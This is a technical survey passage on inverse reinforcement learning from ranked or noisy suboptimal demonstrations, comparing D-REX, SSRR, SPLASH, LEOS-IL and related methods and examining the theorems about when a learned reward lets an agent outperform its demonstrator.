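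In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raise two further objections. First, the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, random actions in those seconds do little harm, but the same number during a difficult manoeuvre may ruin the attempt. Second, some behaviour is worse than random. A simulated cheetah that should run forward goes nowhere on average if it acts at random, but does worse if it runs backward. Noise therefore produces no examples of purposeful failure, so the learned reward's estimate of how bad such failures are is a guess.

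Researchers still use the assumption in other settings. *PROF* (2025) chooses among reward functions written by a language model, favoring those that score an expert's trajectories above copies with random errors in the recorded observations and actions. This avoids running a noisy policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the noisy clone inside a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond, and ranks the human demonstrations above everything the clone produces.

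### Does the ranking lose the size of the drop?

D-REX knows exactly how much noise went into each trajectory, yet uses only the order. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this distorts the reward. They consider three trajectories with increasing noise and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

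log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

One term pushes r₂ down, away from r₁, and the other pushes it up, away from r₃. They balance at r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. If the best trajectory has a return of 10 and the worst 0, this puts the middle one at 5 whether its noise level was 1% or 50%, although a trajectory with 1% noise should be much closer to the best one.

The proof treats r₂ as a number that training can set freely. Training can't do this with a T-REX network because the network scores individual states, and trajectories share many of their states. Suppose the learned reward is a penalty w for each visible mistake. With β = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, trajectories with 0%, 1% and 100% noise contain about 400, 406 and 1,000 mistakes. Training can change only w, so the middle trajectory's return always falls 1% of the way from the best to the worst. With 50% noise instead of 1%, it would contain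 about 700 mistakes and its return would fall halfway.

To move the 1% trajectory to the midpoint, the network would need a feature that distinguishes it from the clean trajectory. A large network could memorize such features from a handful of recordings. Memorizing them is harder with many snippets, because about 60% of 50-step snippets at 1% noise contain no random action. So the theorem describes the direction in which the loss pushes the reward, and how far the reward moves depends on the data and the network. The broader criticism still holds, because the ranking loss does not take the noise levels themselves as input.

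Chen and colleagues also measured how performance declines as noise increases. They injected noise into fully trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks, across three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Return typically stayed high at first, dropped steeply and then levelled off. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fitted the results with an average R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.996, against 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. The Atari fits are less impressive than they look, because each sigmoid has four adjustable parameters and the Atari curves had only five noise levels to fit.

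In any ranking by noise, labels that compare two noise levels on a flat part of the curve carry little information about quality. The curve can be flat at high noise levels, for example, because once a robot has fallen over, more random actions can hardly make its performance worse.

### Fitting the curve first

Chen and colleagues' own method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), uses the noise level as a measurement. It has three phases.

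1. **Generate data.** Train a policy and a provisional reward on the demonstrations with AIRL, a relative of GAIL whose discriminator also yields a reward function. Then run the policy at many noise levels and add up the provisional reward over each trajectory.
2. **Fit the curve.** Find the sigmoid that best predicts these returns from the noise level η:

   σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

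Here c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its position and y₀ the vertical offset.
3. **Fit the final reward.** Train a new network to minimize the squared error between σ(η) and the sum of its rewards over each trajectory.

Each snippet gets a share of its trajectory's target in proportion to its length. If the curve gives a target of 600 for a 1,000-step trajectory, a 100-step snippet from it has a target of 60.

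The targets come from AIRL's provisional reward, since the true reward is hidden. The sigmoid smooths out random errors in the provisional reward, but it can't correct a reward that doesn't match what the demonstrator wanted. If the provisional reward is high for a bad habit, the curve will still fall as noise increases, and the final network will learn to reward that habit.

AIRL's reward may also be unreliable on noisier behaviour, because it is trained to judge the current policy. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced a variant called Noisy-AIRL. About half of the runs in each round proceed normally and the rest include 5% to 25% random actions, so the discriminator is trained on a wider range of states. Each step of a noisy run is weighted in proportion to π(a|s)/π_η(a|s), the action's probability under the clean policy divided by its probability under the noisy one. This corrects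 for the extra random actions and keeps them from dominating the loss.

To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same noisy trajectories from three sources. These are the average correlations between learned and true reward over five sets of data:

| Task | Source of noisy trajectories | SSRR | D-REX loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
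| | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| | Behavioural clone | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| | Behavioural clone | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |
| | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| | Behavioural clone | 0.649 | 0.621 |

In seven of the nine comparisons, the two losses gave correlations within about 0.08 of each other. The midpoint problem therefore seems to do little harm in most cases, though on Ant, a four-legged robot, the ranking loss did far worse with AIRL's data and worse still with Noisy-AIRL's. On Hopper, the source of the trajectories mattered much more than the loss. D-REX's usual combination of cloned data and a ranking loss produced no useful correlation there, while the same loss reached 0.880 on data from Noisy-AIRL.

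Chen and colleagues also changed the simulators so that Hopper and Ant episodes no longer ended when the robot fell. In the standard version, a trajectory's true return is almost proportional to its length, so a reward of +1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true return. Removing this shortcut makes the test harder and more informative, and may partly explain why D-REX did worse on Hopper in their tests than in its original ones.

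For each method, they then trained agents on the reward with the highest correlation out of five. Someone without access to the true reward couldn't make that choice, so the returns are somewhat flattering to both methods:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Agent with SSRR | Agent with D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
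| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR also worked on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues guided a robot arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes in table tennis. Uniformly random speed commands were unsuitable for the arm, so they added smooth bumps to its joint speeds, from none at the lowest of nine noise levels to eight at the highest. The agent trained with SSRR returned the ball 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL. Over ten successful shots, its returns were on average 32% faster than the demonstrations (162 pixels per second against 123). They also had a greater downward acceleration (364 pixels per second squared against 319), which indicates more spin.

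### Weakening the learner

Their objections to random noise led Chen and colleagues to try other ways of making policies worse. S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression) keeps SSRR's curve and regression but trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of quality. It weakens them in one of three ways:

- **Fewer demonstrations.** The policies learn from ten, six, three or one.
- **Smaller networks.** The number of layers falls from five to one, with only four or eight units in each.
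- **Sparser weights.** A penalty pushes more and more of the network's weights towards zero, with coefficients from 0.01 to 100.

A weak learner tends to make consistent mistakes, which come closer than random actions to the way an unskilled person fails. The cost is several full AIRL runs instead of one. The results, next to the earlier ones for SSRR, were very uneven:

| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: return | Ant: correlation | Ant: return |
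|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstrations for S3RR scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained with sparser weights scored more than six times as much as the best demonstration and 2.8 times as much as SSRR's policy. On Ant, all three variants scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298.

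The Ant results also show that an assumed ordering can be wrong. Chen and colleagues expected a stronger penalty to produce a worse policy, and the method ranked the policies accordingly. However, the policies with penalty coefficients of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one with a coefficient of 10 acted at random. The researchers conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

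The correlations do not predict the returns well either. On HalfCheetah, a reward with a correlation of 0.936 led to a return of 573, while one with a correlation of 0.941 led to 2,853. The comparison is rough because the two methods started from different demonstrations, but it shows that a reward can order recorded trajectories well and still be a poor objective to maximize.

### Long games against an opponent

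D-REX keeps T-REX's rule that the snippet from the better-ranked demonstration must not start earlier than the snippet from the worse-ranked one. This can produce wrong labels in games where a player's position can get worse. Suppose two noisy teams each lose a game of capture-the-flag, and the noisier team loses by more. The rule allows D-REX to pair the end of the less noisy game, when the team is already behind, with the start of the noisier game, when the score is still level. D-REX would then label the snippet where the team is behind as the better one.

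In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) adapt D-REX to such games. They tested their method, SPLASH, on simulated capture-the-flag between teams of two boats. A boat has to grab the opposing team's flag and carry it home without being tagged by an opponent.

The first change is to what the clone copies. People controlled the boats by choosing among seven manoeuvres, including attack, flank, guard and retreat, and fixed programs turned these choices into steering. Crowley and colleagues used 50 games, 47 of them wins, to train one clone on the manoeuvres and another on the low-level steering actions. Against a standard computer opponent, the manoeuvre clone won 99 of 100 games and the steering clone won 2. D-REX has to add noise to a competent clone, so whether its central assumption holds depends on what the clone copies.

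SPLASH then replaces random manoeuvres for random actions, and changes the fitting in four ways:

- It compares whole games, keeping one state in 40, so that it never sets an attack in one game against a defence in another.
- It discards a pair if the less noisy game has a lower score or a worse outcome than the noisier one.
- An extra loss term makes the final state of a won game worth more than the starting state, and the final state of a lost game worth less.
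- A smoothness penalty discourages sudden jumps in reward between successive states.

To compare SPLASH with D-REX, Crowley and colleagues used the same clone for both methods and ran it 100 times at each of four noise levels (0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1). They withheld games with less noise, and for SPLASH they also discarded training games with a score above 2, to test whether the reward would extrapolate to better play. SPLASH's predicted returns were much closer to the true ones than D-REX's. Within a single game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated without clearly reflecting either.

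SPLASH uses more than noise, however. It discards pairs by score, which requires an existing measure of success, and its contribution is to turn that occasional signal into a reward for every state. Crowley and colleagues did not train an agent on this reward. Instead, the clone controlled one team in three games between real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. The trials show that the manoeuvres transfer from simulation to water, but they do not test whether maximizing SPLASH's reward improves on the demonstrations.

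### Demonstrators of mixed skill

D-REX creates differences in quality by degrading a single clone. A dataset collected from many people already contains such differences, but they are unlabelled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LEOS-IL for this situation. The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal behaviours, only in different proportions. Demonstrator i behaves optimally with probability αᵢ, the expertise level, which the learner has to estimate.

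Who produced an action is a clue to its quality. Suppose Ann acts optimally 90% of the time, Ben 10%, and both supply the same amount of data. An optimal action then has a 90% chance of being Ann's, and a suboptimal one has a 10% chance. So a network that learns to predict who produced each state-action pair indirectly learns which pairs are good. If Ann and Ben instead act optimally 15% and 5% of the time, the chances are 75% and 47%, and the demonstrator's identity is a much weaker clue.

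LEOS-IL starts with random guesses for the expertise levels. It trains the network, counts how many of each person's actions look optimal, updates the guesses and repeats. It restarts if everyone's estimate comes out nearly the same. LEOS-IL can't determine from the data alone which of the two groups of behaviour is good, so an expert checks five examples, although one proved sufficient.

An agent then trains on the reward −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that an action is optimal. The scoring network keeps learning during this stage, using the agent's own behaviour as examples of suboptimal play. Similarly, *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) repeatedly ranks the agent's latest behaviour below the expert's and refits the reward. Both methods correct the reward in states the agent newly reaches, whereas D-REX keeps its reward fixed. But the correction pulls the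 agent towards the expert data and does not reward improving on it.

Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators with 5,000 state-action pairs each. Expertise levels ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in a harder one. The table gives the agents' average returns. "Best rival" is the strongest other method that also learned from the mixed data.

| Task | LEOS-IL, 10–90% | Best rival | LEOS-IL, 5–15% | Best rival | Optimal policy in the data |
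|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL is far better than competing methods at finding the good behaviour in a poor dataset, but it does not outperform the policy that supplied that behaviour. On HalfCheetah in the easier test, it scored below the dataset's average of 9,989. LEOS-IL picks out the best demonstrated behaviour, whereas D-REX is designed to extrapolate the improvement from random play to the demonstrator beyond anything demonstrated.

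In the easier test, the method estimated expertise almost exactly. In the harder one, it overestimated every demonstrator's expertise, putting the Ant demonstrators at 15% to 25%, but it still ranked them in the right order. The user also had to specify what share of all the data to treat as optimal, which they might not know. In the harder Ant test, the true share was 10%. When Pan and colleagues set the share to 15% instead, the return fell from 5,932 to 3,664, and at 20% it fell to 1,757.

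Pan and colleagues argue that D-REX's premise, that performance always falls as noise increases, may fail in more complex domains. They give no measurements of this and did not compare their method with D-REX. Existing measurements mostly support a decline in average performance on Atari and simulated robots, though cloned policies that get stuck are a known exception. Their criticism that real demonstrators make systematic mistakes, not random ones, is stronger, because no amount of added noise can separate a demonstrator's habits from their intentions.

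### Choosing a ranking

The three sources of rankings fail in different ways, so the choice depends mainly on which assumption is easiest to check.

| | Human | Time-based | Noise-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | someone who can tell the attempts apart | attempts by a learner, in order | recorded actions and somewhere to run a noisy clone |
| Assumes | judgements follow the real goal | later attempts are better | noisier attempts are worse |
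| Typical mistake | confusing attempts of similar quality | mislabelling a temporary setback | treating a habit as part of the goal |
| Quick check | repeat some comparisons | watch early and late attempts | watch the clone at several noise levels |

**Human rankings** are the best choice when there are only a few dozen attempts and they differ visibly. Of the three options, only this one lets a person mark a consistent habit as bad. The rankings don't have to be perfect. T-REX outperformed the demonstrator on five of eight Atari games using error-prone labels from Mechanical Turk. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues found that it tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. They created those errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most of the wrong labels involved attempts of similar quality. A person who misunderstands the goal would make more damaging errors.

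**Time-based rankings** suit demonstrations recorded while a person or program was still improving. On most of the robot datasets, ranking attempts by when the learner produced them worked about as well as ranking them by true score. They are a poor choice for a demonstrator whose skill has stopped changing, because the order of the recordings then doesn't reflect their quality.

Researchers can also use time to order the moments within one attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly use estimates of progress to give robots feedback before a task ends. *Robometer* adds comparisons with real failures and with videos played backwards, which look like a robot undoing its work. Comparisons between whole attempts may not be enough to provide feedback during a task. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a model trained on such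 comparisons picked the successful attempt in at least 92.6% of pairs. But when used to provide step-by-step rewards on four robot tasks, the same kind of training averaged 19.4% on a measure of performance over the course of learning, compared with 36.7% for training on relations between moments.

Noise-based rankings are most useful when the demonstrations are all of similar quality, their actions were recorded and a simulator is available. Running a physical robot on mostly random commands could damage it or hurt someone, so without a simulator the noise has to be gentler, as in the table-tennis experiment, or confined to a learned model. Before fitting a reward, it helps to watch the clone at perhaps five noise levels. If its behaviour looks the same at two of them, pairs drawn from those two levels add mostly wrong labels and should be dropped. If the clone improves with noise, the method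 needs a better clone or a different ranking.

A person can also rank a few of the noisy trajectories, or mark the demonstrator's known bad habits as worse than the alternatives. The T-REX loss can include these comparisons alongside the automatic ones. They help most where the noise-based ranking is wrong, so a few dozen well-chosen comparisons may improve the reward more than thousands of additional automatic pairs.

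## When a ranking is enough to beat the demonstrator

The ranked demonstrations are all suboptimal, and the agent is supposed to do better than the best of them, so the learned reward has to score behaviour that isn't in the ranking. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues give a condition under which an agent trained on a learned reward is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator, and argue that rankings help to meet it.

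### A condition for improvement

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, R̂(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features and w their weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer, so the assumption also fits the networks that T-REX trains. The true reward R* differs from the learned one by an error ε(s) in each state, so R*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s). (This ε is unrelated to the noise level in D-REX.) With all returns measured under the true reward, the agent is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if

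J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The terms are:

- **J(π*) − J(D)** is the demonstrator's shortfall, the gap between the return of the best possible policy π* and the average return of the demonstrations.
- **‖ε‖∞** is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, in either direction.
- **γ** is the discount factor. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ‖ε‖∞ at every step adds up to ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).
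- **ε_Φ** compares the trained policy π̂ with π*. If Φ(π) lists how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted, then ε_Φ is the largest difference between Φ(π*) and Φ(π̂) in any single feature.

The proof compares two losses. The trained agent beats the demonstrator if it falls short of π* by less than the demonstrator does, and its own shortfall is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) + E_π*[Σ γᵗε(sₜ)] − E_π̂[Σ γᵗε(sₜ)]

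The first term is at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. Each of the other two has absolute value at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), so their difference is at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). Adding these bounds gives the right-hand side of the condition.

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The maximum return is then 100, and the condition requires the following:

| Largest reward error | Required shortfall, before adding ε_Φ | Average demonstration, if the best policy earns 100 |
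|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 2 | below 98 |
| 0.1 | more than 20 | below 80 |
| 0.5 | more than 100 | impossible |

The last row makes sense because a reward of 0.5 in every state is never wrong by more than 0.5 but contains no information about the task.

According to the condition, a worse demonstrator is easier to beat, but it also reaches fewer of the states that occur in good play, which makes it harder to learn an accurate reward for those states.

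### Errors outside the demonstrations

The largest error ‖ε‖∞ is taken over all states, including those that no demonstration visited. The trained Breakout agent got much further than the best demonstration, so it spent much of its time on screens unlike any in the training data. The fitting procedure does not limit the error on those screens.

The proof requires a slightly weaker assumption than the theorem states, because only reward errors in states visited by the best policy π* or the trained agent π̂ enter the calculation. The harmful errors are a learned reward that is too low where π* goes or too high where π̂ goes. Demonstrations are likely to miss both kinds of state, because π* does things the demonstrator couldn't do and π̂ goes wherever the learned reward is highest.

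The other weak point is ε_Φ, which is small only if the trained agent behaves much like the best policy. Brown and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning can ensure this once the reward is right. But an agent that exploits a flawed reward behaves very differently from the best policy. Suppose the best policy stays in one place, the exploiting agent stays in another, and "being in the first place" is a feature. The feature's discounted total is 100 for the best policy and 0 for the agent, so ε_Φ is 100 and the condition fails however bad the demonstrator is.

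This part of the theorem can be repaired. The term w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) is the learned return of the best policy minus the learned return of the trained agent. If training maximizes the learned reward, this difference can't be positive, and ε_Φ drops out. If training falls short of that maximum, the gap in learned return is added to the condition, so the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) plus that gap.

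In the repaired version, the risk of exploitation comes entirely from error in the learned reward. If the best policy earns 80 and an agent that fully maximizes the learned reward earns 0, the learned reward must be wrong by at least 0.4 in some state that one of them visits.

The theorem explains when extrapolation works, but nobody can check its condition for a particular reward in practice, because both the error and the shortfall depend on the hidden true reward. The reward's scale is also a problem because the T-REX loss leaves it open, and doubling a perfect reward creates large errors without changing what an agent would learn from it.

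The learned reward's errors do not always have to be small, either. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that when an agent chooses a single action, a reward that ranks all the actions correctly is enough to improve on the starting policy. In longer tasks, ranking the states correctly is not enough, because rewards add up. Suppose three states are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the learned reward gives them 0, 9 and 10. An agent maximizing the learned reward would choose two steps in the middle state over one step in the best state and one in the worst. The first option has a learned return of 18 but a true return of only 2, while the second has a return of 10 under both rewards. To prevent this, the learned reward has to rank whole trajectories correctly, including unseen ones.

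### What the best policy hides

Brown and colleagues begin their case for rankings with an example from Castro, Li and Zhang's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019). An agent chooses once among three actions, whose rewards are, for illustration, 1, 0 and −100. An expert always takes the first action. A learned reward of 1, 0 and 0 explains this behaviour perfectly but assigns the same value to the second and third actions. If the first action later becomes unavailable, an agent trained on that reward has no reason to avoid a loss of 100.

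Proposition 1 in the D-REX paper shows that a reward function can make the expert optimal and still fail to reflect an enormous difference between two other policies. Ranking all three actions in its example corrects this, because the third action must then receive less reward than the second.

A ranking orders outcomes by reward but doesn't measure the gaps between them. If three outcomes have true rewards of 1, 0 and −100, learned rewards of 1, 0 and −0.001 also fit the ranking. Under the learned rewards, an even chance of the first or third outcome has an expected reward of about 0.5, so it looks better than a certain 0, although its true expected reward is −49.5.

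Castro and colleagues tested their ranking method in a simulated room of 16 by 16 squares, where even rows were worth more than odd ones but the optimal policy did not show this difference. They ranked four kinds of behaviour, from the optimal policy down to one that avoided even rows and followed odd ones. The reward learned from this ranking favoured even rows. The resulting policies' performance relative to the optimum was at least 20% better than that of policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which was given only the optimal behaviour.

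### Ambiguity as a volume

Proposition 2 makes the comparison general by measuring reward ambiguity as a volume. If the weight vector w has a length of at most 1, the candidate rewards fill a ball. Learning that policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ adds the constraint

w·(Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂)) ≥ 0

which cuts the ball in half with a plane through its centre and keeps one side. The ambiguity is the volume that remains after all the cuts.

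Knowing the optimal policy gives one constraint on the reward function for every other policy. A complete ranking of all policies gives the same constraints and adds comparisons among the remaining policies. Extra constraints can't increase the volume of the set of possible reward functions, so a complete ranking leaves at most as much ambiguity as knowing the optimal policy.

In the three-action example, the weights are the three rewards, so the fractions follow from symmetry. Knowing that the first action is best leaves a third of the ball, and knowing the full ranking leaves a sixth. But if a person says only that the second action is better than the third, half the ball remains, and the first action is best in a third of that half, the same fraction as before the comparison.

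T-REX is in this last position because it ranks only suboptimal behaviour. Proposition 2 doesn't apply to it, since the proposition assumes a complete ranking, which would include the optimal policy. The agent can learn about better attempts from ranked mediocre ones only through features they share, such as broken bricks in Breakout.

### Are seven comparisons enough?

Corollary 1 in the D-REX paper puts a number on how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. To remove x% of it, the corollary requires

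k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

random constraints. For 99% this comes to 6.64, so seven comparisons would do, and ten would remove 99.9%. Brown and colleagues derive the formula by drawing comparisons at random from all true comparisons between possible trajectories, and by making simplifying assumptions under which each one eliminates half of the wrong rewards still in play. They acknowledge that nobody can draw such comparisons in practice.

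Even random comparisons don't keep halving the set of candidate rewards. They quickly eliminate rewards that point the opposite way from the true one, which fail nearly every comparison. The remaining candidates are increasingly those that are almost right and pass nearly every comparison, so each new comparison eliminates a smaller share of them.

With two features and comparisons spread evenly over all directions, a candidate reward at an angle of θ degrees from the true reward gets θ/180 of the comparisons wrong. Averaged over all angles, k comparisons leave exactly 1/(k + 1) of the ambiguity. Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, whereas the corollary gives 0.8%. Removing 99% of the ambiguity takes 99 comparisons.

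With many features, comparisons keep halving the set of candidate rewards for longer, but the remaining volume is a poorer measure of reward quality. Given 100 features, seven random comparisons eliminate about 99% of the candidates. The average survivor still gets only about 51% of further random comparisons right, barely better than guessing. In 100 dimensions, almost all vectors, including most of the survivors, are nearly at right angles to the true reward vector.

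Statisticians know this problem as learning a linear separator, a flat boundary between two classes. For examples drawn evenly from a ball, *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives the number of random labelled examples required as proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the number of features, ε the tolerated share of mistakes and δ the accepted chance of failure. Once there are enough examples, halving the mistakes takes about twice as many. Exponentially faster learning is possible if the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. T-REX can't do this to any great extent, because it works with a fixed set of recordings.

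### Sixty-six pairs, eleven constraints

Real comparisons are not random either. Successive stages of one learning program, like those behind the Breakout demonstrations, probably differ in similar ways.

The pairs also overlap. If the reward is linear, the return of a trajectory τ is w·Φ(τ). Number the twelve demonstrations from worst to best. Requiring each to beat the one just below it gives 11 constraints:

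w·(Φ(τ₂) − Φ(τ₁)) > 0, …, w·(Φ(τ₁₂) − Φ(τ₁₁)) > 0

The constraints on all other pairs follow from these. For example, Φ(τ₃) − Φ(τ₁) is the sum of the first two differences, so a reward that ranks τ₂ above τ₁ and τ₃ above τ₂ must also rank τ₃ above τ₁. The 66 pairs therefore contain at most 11 independent constraints. Castro and colleagues' method has the same structure, with k ranks separated by k − 1 margins.

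The last layer of the T-REX network for Atari has 64 features. With those features held fixed, 11 constraints leave at least 53 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the learned return difference between any two demonstrations. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where comparisons can't identify a direction in which none of the compared pairs differ.

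Snippets do constrain more directions, but their mislabelled pairs add wrong constraints too.

More varied demonstrations would help more. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that p + 1 suitably independent trajectories are enough for a linear reward with p features, if people also state how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. For 64 features, 65 trajectories would be enough. According to the paper, real datasets will probably need significantly more comparisons, because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to compare.

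Comparisons can rule out almost all possible rewards and still leave disastrous ones. Suppose a reward has seven features, and comparisons have narrowed six of the weights to 1% of their original range. Only about a trillionth of the original volume of possible weights is left. If the seventh feature describes a loophole that no demonstration used, its weight is still unconstrained. That weight is positive in about half of the remaining rewards, which gives an agent maximizing one of them a reason to look for the loophole. More comparisons of the same kind can't help, and in some experiments even thousands were not enough.

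### How much comes from the ranking itself

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much comparisons can help when they reveal nothing about answers that weren't compared. In their model, each answer to a question has its own reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Comparing 12 answers in all 66 pairs ranks them, and the best is on average 1.63σ better than a typical answer. Comparing 100 answers takes 4,950 pairs and raises the gain only to 2.51σ. In general, the gain from M comparisons grows no faster than the square root of log M.

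If Breakout worked like this, ranking twelve games would only let an agent repeat the best one. The agent's actual improvement therefore depended on features that carried over to new situations. The ranking showed which features to reward, but did not guarantee that they would still be worth rewarding later in the game.

Aouad and colleagues also tested whether growth is slow for reward models that do generalize. They fitted language models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a much larger model in place of a human, and measured the gain on new questions. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, whereas a straight line accounted for at most 57%. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

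The analysis also limits how far the agent should move from its starting policy, whereas T-REX sets no such limit. The useful distance, measured as a divergence between the choices of the starting and new policies, grows only with log M. Searching further risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A theorist can study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour, instead of choosing one reward. For a single optimal expert, these are the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

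This set is always large. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to "shaping", however much data there is. Shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Such differences are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Ambiguity is dangerous when the rewards in the set disagree about what to do, and the set's volume doesn't distinguish these disagreements from harmless differences.

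Suboptimal experts can shrink the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several others, with a known limit on how much worse each of them is. In the paper's example, the optimal expert takes one action and a second expert takes another. If the second expert's return is at most 0.1 lower, the rewards of the two actions can differ by at most 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, this eliminates about four fifths of the reward combinations that the optimal expert alone would allow. A second expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the first, or if its limit is so loose that any reward satisfies it.

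Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. Their method instead uses a declared upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. A reward stays in the set of candidates only if, under that reward, every demonstrator is within its declared bound of the best policy. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. The true reward stays in the set as long as the declared bounds are correct.

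Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards that remain. Both limit how suboptimal the truly best policy can look under any of them:

- If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, the limit is the distance between the two plus the mixture's average declared bound.
- No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator exposes it. Under the wrong reward, that demonstrator would fall short by more than the declared bound allows. This works only if the declared bounds are close to the actual shortfalls.

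The test of the second case used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. None of them showed the best behaviour, but together they showed every part of it. With a single demonstrator, the truly best policy fell short by 0.389 under the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. A maximum-likelihood method that fits one reward to the pooled data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

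A ranking helps little here because demonstrators who each know a different portal have no natural order. Kim and colleagues left a ranking method out of the comparison for this reason, and because it performed worse than both other methods.

Their approach requires knowing bounds on how far each demonstrator is from an optimum that nobody has observed. If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, but a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

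The set also contains a constant reward, which a strict ranking would rule out. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. They also propose an optional penalty on actions that no demonstrator tried in a given state. With a penalty of 0.5 and at least one demonstrator declared to be within 0.1 of optimal, a policy that spends 40% of its time on untried actions must look suboptimal by at least 0.1. The penalty reduces the risk of exploitation by keeping the agent close to what the demonstrators did, but it would also discourage much of what a T-REX agent does to outperform its demonstrator.

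### Assumptions about the reward or the learner

Learning from imperfect demonstrations also comes with guarantees if the learner already knows a short list of possible rewards. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions that may each have many acceptable answers. If the true reward is one of |R| candidates, their method comes close to the demonstrator's average score. Apart from constant factors, after m demonstrations the remaining gap is at most

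√(Δ·log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

where Δ is the demonstrator's own shortfall. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 0.007 for a perfect demonstrator and 0.044 for one with a shortfall of 0.2. Maximum-likelihood imitation can fail in the same setting, because it tries to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

The guarantee is only that the learner will nearly match the demonstrator. For neural networks, Joshi and colleagues estimate log|R| at up to 32 times the number of parameters, so the guarantee requires far more demonstrations than T-REX uses.

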